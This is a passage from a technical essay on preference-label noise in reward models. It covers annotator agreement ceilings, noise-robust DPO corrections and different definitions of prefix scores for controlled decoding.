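Agreement between two annotators depends on the same probabilities. They agree if both prefer the first response or both prefer the second:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]$$

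Getting from $A$ to $C$ requires an assumption about how $p$ varies between pairs. The usual one is that every pair has a truly better response, and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one at the same rate $\varepsilon$ on every pair. Then

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}, \qquad C = 1-\varepsilon$$

Agreement of 73% between annotators implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.16 and an accuracy ceiling of 84%. A scorer can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, because a perfect scorer adds no errors of its own.

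The result changes a lot if the disagreement comes from near-ties. Suppose that annotators never err on clear pairs and toss a coin on the others. Agreement of 73% then means that 54% of the pairs are coin tosses. A scorer can match only half of those labels, so the ceiling is 73% too. These two cases are the extremes, and in general

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

To see why, let $u = |2p-1|$, which is 0 when annotators split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Then $A = (1+\mathbb{E}[u^2])/2$ and $C = (1+\mathbb{E}[u])/2$. Because $u$ is between 0 and 1, its average lies between the average of $u^2$ and the square root of that average.

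| Labels | Agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 63–75% |
| Summaries, annotators in the training data | 72% | 72–83% |
| General instructions, training annotators | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| General instructions, second group | 77.3% | 77–87% |

Majority votes can help narrow the range. In the summarisation study, replacing one annotator's label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all disagreement had come from coin tosses, voting would not have helped, since a majority of three coin tosses is as random as one. If everyone, including the researchers, had the same error rate on every pair, agreement should have risen to about 78%. The observed 77% is much closer to the equal-error case, which suggests a ceiling in the upper part of the range. The minority labels may not be mistakes,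 though, because the numbers would be the same if, on each pair, a stable 17% of people preferred the other summary.

The range for Anthropic's data is rougher, because it treats researchers and crowdworkers as a single pool. If the researchers had always been right and the workers' errors had been random, no scorer could have matched more than 63% of the workers' labels. But Mudgal and colleagues' reward model matched 70.9% and Nikulkov's matched 72.2%. So either the workers erred less often on the full test set, or their choices followed patterns that the researchers didn't share and a model could learn. These results show that the ceiling for Anthropic's labels is at least about 71%. The ceiling may not be much higher, which would leave the reward models little room for improvement. But it can't explain why the prefix scorers matched only 63%.

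### Correcting a measured accuracy

The same assumptions allow an estimate of how often a scorer picks the truly better response. Call this true accuracy $a$. The scorer matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a = \frac{m-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, uses a three-label version of this correction. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the correction raised the model's agreement with people from 60% to 69%. As a check, the researchers predicted how often three annotators would all agree, and the prediction was close to the observed 59%.

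For the controlled decoding experiment, the corrected figures depend heavily on the assumed flip rate:

| Flip rate ε | Reward model | Prefix scorer (CD-Q) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.9% | 63.1% | 7.8 points |
| 0.1 | 76.1% | 66.4% | 9.8 points |
| 0.2 | 84.8% | 71.8% | 13.0 points |
| 0.25 | 91.8% | 76.2% | 15.6 points |

A flip rate above 0.291 is impossible under these assumptions, since the reward model's true accuracy would have to exceed 100%. Random errors multiply every true difference in accuracy by $1-2\varepsilon$, so they can narrow a measured gap but not create one. The true gap implied by a given measurement therefore grows with the assumed flip rate.

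This conclusion assumes that the error rate is the same on every pair, which is unrealistic if annotators err mostly on close calls. Suppose half the pairs are clear and always labeled correctly, while 40% of the labels on the other half are wrong. The average flip rate is again 0.2. A scorer that is right on 90% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones has a true accuracy of 72.5% and a measured accuracy of 70.5%. The formula would adjust the measured accuracy to 84%, far above the true 72.5%. The 84.8% in the table may be inflated in the same way.

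Uneven errors can even create a gap between equally accurate scorers. Another scorer that was right on 72.5% of both kinds of pair would have the same true accuracy, but its measured accuracy would be only 63.5%. Noise of this kind could in principle produce a gap like the one Mudgal and colleagues found, but only if the prefix scorer were as accurate on close calls as on clear pairs, and much better than the reward model on the close ones. That seems unlikely for a model trained to copy the reward model's scores.

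The correction also fails when a scorer shares the annotators' biases. Suppose annotators wrongly choose the longer response on 20% of pairs and label the rest correctly. A scorer that makes the same errors has a true accuracy of 80% and a measured accuracy of 100%. A scorer that is also right 80% of the time but errs independently of the annotators has a measured accuracy of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so the shared bias raises measured accuracy by 32 points.

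Reward models learn some habits of the people who label their data. In the InstructGPT study, they predicted the choices of annotators who had labeled their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other annotators with 69.6% accuracy. The reward models of Bai and colleagues gave a much higher score to the inaccurate explanation of US elections, which a hurried annotator might also prefer.

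Scorers can also favour one group of annotators without any training on that group's labels. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the crowdworkers and the screened experts who labelled MultiPref. On 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random errors could explain most of that, since a flip rate of 0.16 would produce about 7%. But three language models, prompted to judge the same responses, all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. If the groups had differed only through random errors at equal rates, the models should have agreed equally with both. Jha does not settle on a cause, but suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data.

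In the controlled decoding experiment, Anthropic's crowdworkers produced both the training and test labels, so the reward model could gain measured accuracy by learning the crowdworkers' biases. The prefix scorers may have had more difficulty learning some of those biases from Reddit text. Part of the 7.8-point gap could therefore exist because the prefix scorers imitated the crowdworkers less closely, not because they were worse at recognising better responses. Testing all the scorers on labels from a different group of annotators would show how much of the gap this explains.

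## How label noise changes a reward model, and how training can correct for it

Random errors in preference labels push a reward model's scores closer together but mostly preserve their order, so they have little effect on pairwise accuracy, which depends only on that order. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm because the model can learn the pattern. Many correction methods assume random errors, and some do worse than no correction when that assumption fails.

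### Random flips shrink the margins

Suppose people truly prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a random error then reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$. A label in favour of A is either a correct record of a preference for A or a reversed record of a preference for B. Its probability is therefore

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

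The reward model is trained on the recorded labels, so the Bradley–Terry loss fits it to $q$ instead of $p$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, $q$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is, so the model still scores the better response higher. But the difference between the two scores, usually called the margin, gets smaller. In the Bradley–Terry model, the learned margin equals $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For example, a true margin of 2 means that $p$ is about 0.88. At a flip rate of 0.2, $q$ is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.2, or about 0.73, and the learned margin is about 1.

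| True margin | Learned at ε = 0.1 | Learned at ε = 0.2 | Learned at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

Label noise shrinks large margins the most. However much better A is, $q$ can't exceed $1-\varepsilon$, so at a flip rate of 0.2 no learned margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The reward model therefore learns similar margins for clear and overwhelming differences in quality.

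The shrunken margins are also inconsistent with each other. If A is two points better than B, and B is two points better than C, the labels imply a margin of 0.99 for each step but only 1.32 for A over C. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't match all three margins. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit keeps the responses in the right order and puts adjacent responses about 0.79 points apart.

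With uneven data, the compromise can get the overall order wrong, even though random flips preserve the order of the pairs that people compared. Suppose A is truly 5 points better than C, and B is 4 points better than C. People compare A with C directly, but B and C are each compared only with a response halfway between them. At a flip rate of 0.2, the fit puts A 1.36 points above C and B 1.97 points above C, so B wrongly ranks above A.

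### Flips that depend on the pair

Real errors are unlikely to be equally common on every pair. If the flip rate varies but stays below 0.5 everywhere, the labels for each pair still favour the better response. This can change when errors are more common in one direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes this case with two flip rates:

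$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,p + \varepsilon_1\,(1-p)$$

Suppose annotators are biased towards long responses. Let $p$, the probability that people truly prefer the longer response, be 0.4, and suppose annotators never reverse a preference for the longer response but reverse 30% of the preferences for the shorter one. Then $q$ is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The reward model learns to score the longer response 0.32 points higher, when it should score it 0.41 points lower. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, but they reverse the order, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the model more confident in the wrong order.

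### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Researchers can measure the effect of noise by deliberately reversing labels. Shen and colleagues did this with four preference datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that reward models are hardly affected until 30–40% of the labels are reversed, though their figures for 30% show a somewhat larger effect. At that level, the models kept 92–95% of their best accuracy on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, 93–95% on UltraFeedback, and 79–93% on Anthropic's dataset.

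These percentages understate the loss, since a scorer that guesses at random already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means falling to 63% and losing about a third of its lead over chance. Keeping 79% would mean falling to about 55%.

As the formula predicts, the margins shrank as the flip rate rose, and the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. They moved fastest for Anthropic's data and the chatbot comparisons, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that Anthropic's labels were noisier to begin with. The flips also improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, because the models had been overconfident.

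*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tracked accuracy and margins separately on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. It trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and repeated each run with several random seeds. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% were flipped. But the smaller model's average margin halved at a flip rate of about 16%, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. If a model matched the label probabilities exactly, its margin should at least halve by a flip rate of 25%, so the larger model probably did not match them exactly.

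What the model rewards can also change while its accuracy stays steady. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the same model trained on unflipped labels. With 30% flipped, it ranked 20% differently. The correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Length had more influence on the scores as the labels carried less information about quality.

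Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. Annotators are also most likely to err on close pairs, so tests that flip labels uniformly at random may underestimate the harm.

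Wu used each reward model to pick the best of K responses to each of 200 prompts, with K up to 64, and judged the selected responses with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. Yet every noisy reward model gave higher scores to its own selections as K grew, so a developer could not have detected the problem from those scores.

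A 2026 study used graded labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate a comparison on seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The training loss used these levels, so the model is not a plain Bradley–Terry model. The researchers replaced some of the labels with random levels and tested the results on RewardBench, a public collection of test pairs:

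| Share of labels replaced at random | Labels that change winner | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | about 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | about 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | about 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | about 43% | 53.2% |

The middle column is calculated for pairs that were not rated as ties. Three of the seven levels favour the other response, so a random replacement changes the winner three times in seven. Accuracy at 50% replacement is therefore best compared with accuracy at a flip rate of about 21%, though another 7% of the labels became ties. Replacing every label left no information, and accuracy fell to about chance.

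In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level, which can create or break a tie but never swaps the winner. Accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no clear trend, and the highest figure came from moving every label. Differences of a few points in these experiments, including the fall from 84.3% to 80.4%, may therefore be due to chance.

### Tolerance and a low ceiling

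A reward model can learn well from labels that are 30% wrong, even though the same noise in a test set keeps its measured accuracy low. Many training pairs share features, such as a polite tone or a factual error, and random mistakes about a feature cancel out over thousands of pairs. Testing compares the model's choice with each label separately, so a correct choice is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong. If 30% of all labels were reversed at random, a model with enough training data could learn to rank every pair correctly and still match only 70% of the test labels.

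Label errors cancel out only when there is enough data. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show for a simplified model that their corrected training method needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as training on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. The factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2, 6.3 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. Large preference datasets often have enough pairs for this at moderate flip rates. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 pairs, or a tenth of a dataset, often did about as well on RewardBench as the whole. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation where noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Reward still improved along the same type of curve as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise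 to average out.

These experiments also flipped labels in datasets that were already noisy. When errors are independent, their factors of $1-2\varepsilon$ multiply. If 20% of a dataset's labels were already wrong and a researcher flipped another 30%, the combined factor would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which corresponds to a flip rate of 38%. A noisy dataset can tolerate fewer additional errors, which may be why accuracy fell furthest in one of the tests on Anthropic's data.

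### Building the flip rate into the loss

If the flip rate is known, training can correct for it. Much of the work on these corrections concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives a response a high score if training has made it more probable than it was under the starting model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these implicit scores, so the same corrections also work for ordinary reward models.

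Write $d$ for the score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, and $\ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$ for the usual loss. Label smoothing, known in this setting as conservative DPO or cDPO, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)$$

On a single pair, this loss is smallest at $d = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or about 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Without smoothing, the model could always reduce the loss by widening the margin, even if the label was wrong. Smoothing therefore discourages the model from memorising individual labels, but it doesn't restore the margins lost to noise. On average, it changes the fit as much as flipping the labels again at the same rate would, so the true margin of 2 that noise had reduced to about 1 would fall further, to 0.56.

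Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. To see why, let $\delta$ be the margin in favour of the true winner. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, in which case $d = \delta$, and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, in which case $d = -\delta$. The average of the numerator is

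$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(\delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\delta)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-\delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\delta)\big]$$

The terms with $\ell(-\delta)$ cancel, which leaves $\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(\delta) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\delta)$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $\ell(\delta)$, the clean loss.

The price is a higher variance. Reversing a label changes the numerator by exactly $\delta$, so the variance of the loss on one pair is

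$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

For a margin of 2, the clean loss is 0.13. The standard deviation of the robust loss is 0.75 at a flip rate of 0.1, 1.3 at 0.2 and 4.9 at 0.4. It grows without limit as the flip rate approaches 0.5, where the labels contain no information. The loss on a single pair also has no lower limit. As $d$ grows, so does the subtracted term, so a network large enough to memorise its labels can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins. The proof concerns the average over possible label errors, but a network trained repeatedly on one set of labels can exploit that set.

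Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and reversed 40% of 10,000 training labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with the robust version, which matched DPO on clean labels. When they trained separate reward models and then used PPO, the average reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. The conditions were favourable because they kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and reversed labels at random at a single rate.

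In practice the flip rate is unknown, and single labels don't reveal it. If 73% of labels favour one type of response, its true lead could be two points with a flip rate of 0.2 or one point with no flips. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But held-out labels are usually noisy as well. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) cautions that corrections based on estimated error rates can be brittle in reward modelling, because the rates are hard to identify in high-dimensional problems.

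### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single flip rate with an estimate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. A small logistic model computes it from the lengths of the two responses, how probable the language model finds them, and their implicit scores. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded label, with possible flips included:

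$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the recorded label according to the current scores. Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss with a single flip rate and set it aside because its average differs from the clean loss. Xu and colleagues show that the same scores still minimize both losses if the flip rates are correct.

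The corrections differ most in how strongly they push the scores towards a recorded label. The following table shows the strength of that push at a flip rate of 0.2, for different values of the probability the model currently assigns to the label. A negative number means that training narrows the margin.

| Loss | Label 10% likely | Label 50% likely | Label 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
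| Label smoothing | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPO | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Flip rate for each pair | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Robust DPO makes the largest updates on labels that look wrong, and depends on the correct labels to outweigh them. The loss of Xu and colleagues gives such labels little weight, and reverses the update if a pair's estimated flip rate exceeds 0.5. This protects a model that is already mostly right. If the model's initial predictions are wrong, the same mechanism could discount or reverse correct labels, so the accuracy of the early estimates matters.

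Xu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with a language model of 1 billion parameters. A simulated annotator reversed labels according to features of the pair, and the researchers measured accuracy on test pairs without added flips:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
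| Flip rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

At 40% label noise, robust DPO did worse than making no correction. The new method lost almost nothing, but the test suited it because the simulated annotator's errors followed a fixed rule based on the same family of features that the method uses. The annotator flipped every pair whose computed flip probability exceeded 0.8. A harder version of the test gave the method only the length features. But human errors may depend on things that none of these features capture, such as whether the annotator knows the subject. The proof that the flip estimates converge also assumes that the model already has the true preference probabilities, which training is supposed to find.

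### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Other methods try to limit the influence of doubtful pairs without estimating a flip rate. Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) introduced in *Learning Where It Matters*, changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most.

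The researchers trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's pairs, and reversed labels so as to create a bias towards short responses. They compared GAPO with plain DPO and with Dr. DPO, an earlier method designed for noisy preferences:

| Share of labels flipped by length | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
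| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

When 10% of the labels were reversed by length, Dr. DPO was much more accurate than plain DPO. From 20% on, it was less accurate than plain DPO and ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly. Perhaps a method that discounts labels that disagree with the rest starts to discount the correct ones once the bias is strong enough. GAPO's accuracy declined more slowly, but at 40% it was no better than plain DPO. The differences were much smaller when labels were reversed at random. With 40% reversed this way, DPO reached 57.0% accuracy, Dr. DPO 58.8% and GAPO 59.8%. Reversing 10% of the labels by length therefore reduced plain DPO's accuracy more than reversing 40% at random.

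GAPO only weakly identifies wrong labels. In a run with 20% of the labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were wrong, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth, so most of the pairs it discounted were correctly labelled.

Training can also guard against the worst case, in which someone flips labels deliberately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) calculates how much flipping each pair's label could affect training, then removes or gives less weight to the pairs with the greatest potential effect. The calculation doesn't depend on the label, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label. But the method also removes or gives less weight to correctly labeled pairs that could have taught the model most.

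Confidence is another possible basis for the weights. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small reward model on 30% of the human labels and use it to relabel the remaining pairs. Each new label gets the weight

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(m) - 0.5\big)$$

where $m$ is the small model's margin. A margin of 0 gives a weight of 0, a margin of 1 gives 0.46, and a margin of 2 gives 0.76. A larger language model then learns from the weighted pairs.

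On Anthropic's data, the small models agreed with only 63–64% of the human labels, but a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on their weighted labels did better than one trained on all the human labels. A separate reward model scored its responses above the starting model's in 75.2% of cases, compared with 72.7% for the model trained on human labels. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model from a different family, training on the human labels did better, by 71.9% to 69.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the judge was a reward model that may share some of the small model's preferences.

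The weights reflect the small model's confidence, not the annotators'. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry margins did not predict which pairs people disagreed about, so weighting by margin probably won't identify those pairs. It would also give full weight to a bias that the small model had learned well. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response avoids this circularity. In the HelpSteer2 experiments without added noise, the model that used such ratings made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a Bradley–Terry model that ignored them.

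### The part of the problem that remains

All these corrections act before a prefix scorer is trained. They could give it a better reward model to learn from, with wider margins and less weight on length. They can't be applied when training the prefix scorer itself, because it learns from the reward model's scores and has no preference labels to smooth, reweight or discard. The scorer still has to learn the average outcome of each prefix from a limited number of examples, which CD-FUDGE did poorly even when the reward was an exact function of length.

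## What the score of an unfinished response means

Controlled decoding scores a prefix by the average reward of its completions. Other methods use the reward of the best completion, a compromise between the best and the average, or the chance that the prefix belongs to a preferred response. These scores can rank the same two prefixes differently, so a prefix scorer can look inaccurate just because it was trained on one score and tested on another.

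For a complete response, the first three scores all equal the reward. The choice of definition therefore can't directly explain the 63% that Mudgal and colleagues measured on complete responses, though it does affect how well a scorer steers.

### Four definitions and an example

The mean reward is the value function $V$ from the first section. The best-completion score is the highest reward that any completion of the prefix could earn. The soft value lies between the two. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define it as

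$$Q_\beta(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big]$$

where the average is again over the base model's completions. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, and a smaller $\beta$ gives them more. As $\beta$ grows, the soft value approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the best completion. The fourth score is the probability that a response beginning with the prefix wins a comparison.

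Suppose every completion of prefix A earns 0.5, while completions of prefix B earn 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0.

| Score | Prefix A | Prefix B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Best completion | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | A |
| Soft value, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | B |
| Chance of winning against the other prefix | 70% | 30% | A |

For B at $\beta = 0.5$, the soft value is $0.5 \log(0.7 + 0.3\,e^{2})$, or 0.54. The ranking switches at a $\beta$ of about 0.59. The last row assumes that annotators compare one completion of each prefix and always prefer the higher reward. That score also depends on what each prefix is compared with. If A and B were compared only with responses that earn 0.6, A would never win and B would win 30% of the time.

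If every reward is 0 or 1, the mean and the soft value rank unfinished responses in the same order, because each is an increasing function of the chance of success alone. The rankings can differ when rewards take more than two values, as the scores of preference reward models do.

The best definition depends on what happens after the choice. The mean reward is defined for the case where the base model writes the rest without help. In practice the steering usually continues, and the soft value accounts for this. Rohatgi and colleagues start from the distribution over complete responses that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. One can sample from it token by token using the reweighting formula from the first section, with $Q_\beta$ in place of $V$ and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Mudgal and colleagues' proof in favour of $V$ is for a different objective,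 which weighs reward against divergence separately at each token.

In the example, continued steering at $\beta = 0.5$ raises B's chance of earning a reward of 1 from 0.30 to 0.76. This puts B's expected reward well above A's, and subtracting the divergence penalty gives the 0.54 in the table.

The best-completion score suits a procedure that always keeps the top-scoring prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which such a procedure fails if it scores prefixes by their mean reward. Each response is 20 random binary digits. A response that begins with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise nothing. A response that begins with 1 always gets about 0.002. The mean reward is about 0.001 after a 0 and 0.002 after a 1, so the procedure picks 1 and gives up the chance of a reward 500 times larger. With best-completion scores, it would find the best response.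 But if the base model had to finish alone after the 0, it would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts.

The mean has a practical advantage because a scorer can learn it by fitting the rewards of sampled completions, although single samples are noisy. No sample directly shows the reward of the best possible completion.

### Ordinary reward models on unfinished text

A simpler approach is to score each prefix with an ordinary reward model instead of a prefix scorer. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) did this in ARGS ("alignment as reward-guided search"). Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this is not guaranteed to work, because a reward model trained only on complete responses may give prefixes arbitrary scores.

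The proof treats a response's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training constrains only the total. For a response of 100 tokens, that leaves one equation with 100 unknowns, so very different running totals can fit the same preference labels. In an extreme case, only the last token contributes. Such a reward model could rank complete responses perfectly, yet steering with it would have no effect until the final token.

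In Nikulkov's experiments, most standard reward models ranked half-finished responses with about chance accuracy, which shows that the problem can occur in practice. Rashid and colleagues also ran a small test in which two people chose the more promising summary from each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of complete pairs, but on only 50% of pairs cut to a quarter of their length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters. These percentages are rough because there were only ten pairs at each length.

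However, the theorem describes what training permits, and what training usually produces may be much better. A network that has learned to penalise insults in complete responses will probably also penalise them in unfinished ones. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) measured how well partial scores predict final ones in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate responses of up to 128 tokens to 50 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and scored the responses with a small reward model after every block of 32 tokens. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.

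They also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It rose from 0.42 after one block to 0.84 after three. If there were no ties, the partial score ordered about 71% of pairs the same way as the final score after one block, and 92% after three. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) also found positive correlations, using another reward model and 100 prompts from a different dataset.

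These correlations measure how well a reward model's partial score matches its own later score, which may be wrong. Assuming independent errors, if a partial score matches the final ranking on 71% of pairs, and the final ranking matches 70% of human labels, the partial score should match about 58% of labels. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu et al., 2025) reports similar figures on Anthropic's data. When both responses in a pair were cut to the same length, ordinary reward models ranked the eventual winner higher on 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

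Some reward models give useful scores to unfinished text and others don't. The theorem gives reason to expect this variation, since nothing in the training forces prefix scores to be good or bad. A developer who wants to score unfinished text with a reward model has to test the model on prefixes first.

### Prefixes that inherit labels

Rashid and colleagues address this by training on prefixes explicitly. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length $i$, assume the prefix of the preferred response is also the preferred prefix, and apply the usual Bradley–Terry loss to the two prefixes.

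The training data includes prefixes at only a random sample of lengths, since using every prefix would multiply the data by the length of the responses. In the summarisation experiment, twice as many partial pairs as complete pairs gave the best results, and three times as many brought no improvement.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, they prove, the scores satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_{\le i}) - r(x, y'_{\le i})\big) = P\big(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x,\, y_{\le i},\, y'_{\le i}\big)$$

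The right-hand side is the probability that a response in the dataset beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second, which is the fourth definition. It depends on how the responses in the dataset continue, not on the base model. A developer can therefore use the same scorer with a new base model, whereas a controlled decoding scorer needs retraining on new completions. But the scores may be wrong for a base model that completes responses differently from the models that generated the dataset's responses.

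One score per prefix also can't always reproduce these probabilities. In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time. If every completion of a third prefix, C, earns 0.6, then C always beats A but beats B only 70% of the time. To match the first two results, C's score would have to be infinitely higher than A's, and A's score higher than B's, so C would have to beat B every time. Training finds scores that compromise between such comparisons.

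Inherited labels are least informative early in a response. If two responses open with the same words, the same prefix wins once and loses once. If the losing response goes wrong only in its last sentence, the label still marks down its first sentence. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a response's quality is the sum of many small contributions, independent and equally variable along its length, and the label on the complete response is always correct. The response that leads after a fraction $f$ of the text then wins with probability

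$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}$$

In the model, the inherited label contradicts the quality of the text so far on 40% of pairs after a tenth of the text, 25% halfway and 10% after nine tenths. The model also implies a correlation of 0.5 between partial and final quality after a quarter of the text, close to the 0.51 that Quamar and colleagues measured.

These contradictions are label noise if the scorer is meant to judge the text so far, but not if it is meant to predict which response will win. For prediction, each inherited label is a fair sample of the outcome, and the contradictions average out with enough data. But a flip rate of 40% leaves little signal in each label, so early prefixes need many more examples than late ones.

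Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stand in for human annotators and compare partial texts. Their judgements matched the inherited labels less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. Random choices would match about half the time, so the lower figure may partly reflect ties or biases in the judge models. Ordinary reward models agreed with the judge models on more than 65% of pairs at every length. This suggests that a reward model applied to a prefix mostly measures how good the text looks so far, which isn't one of the four definitions.

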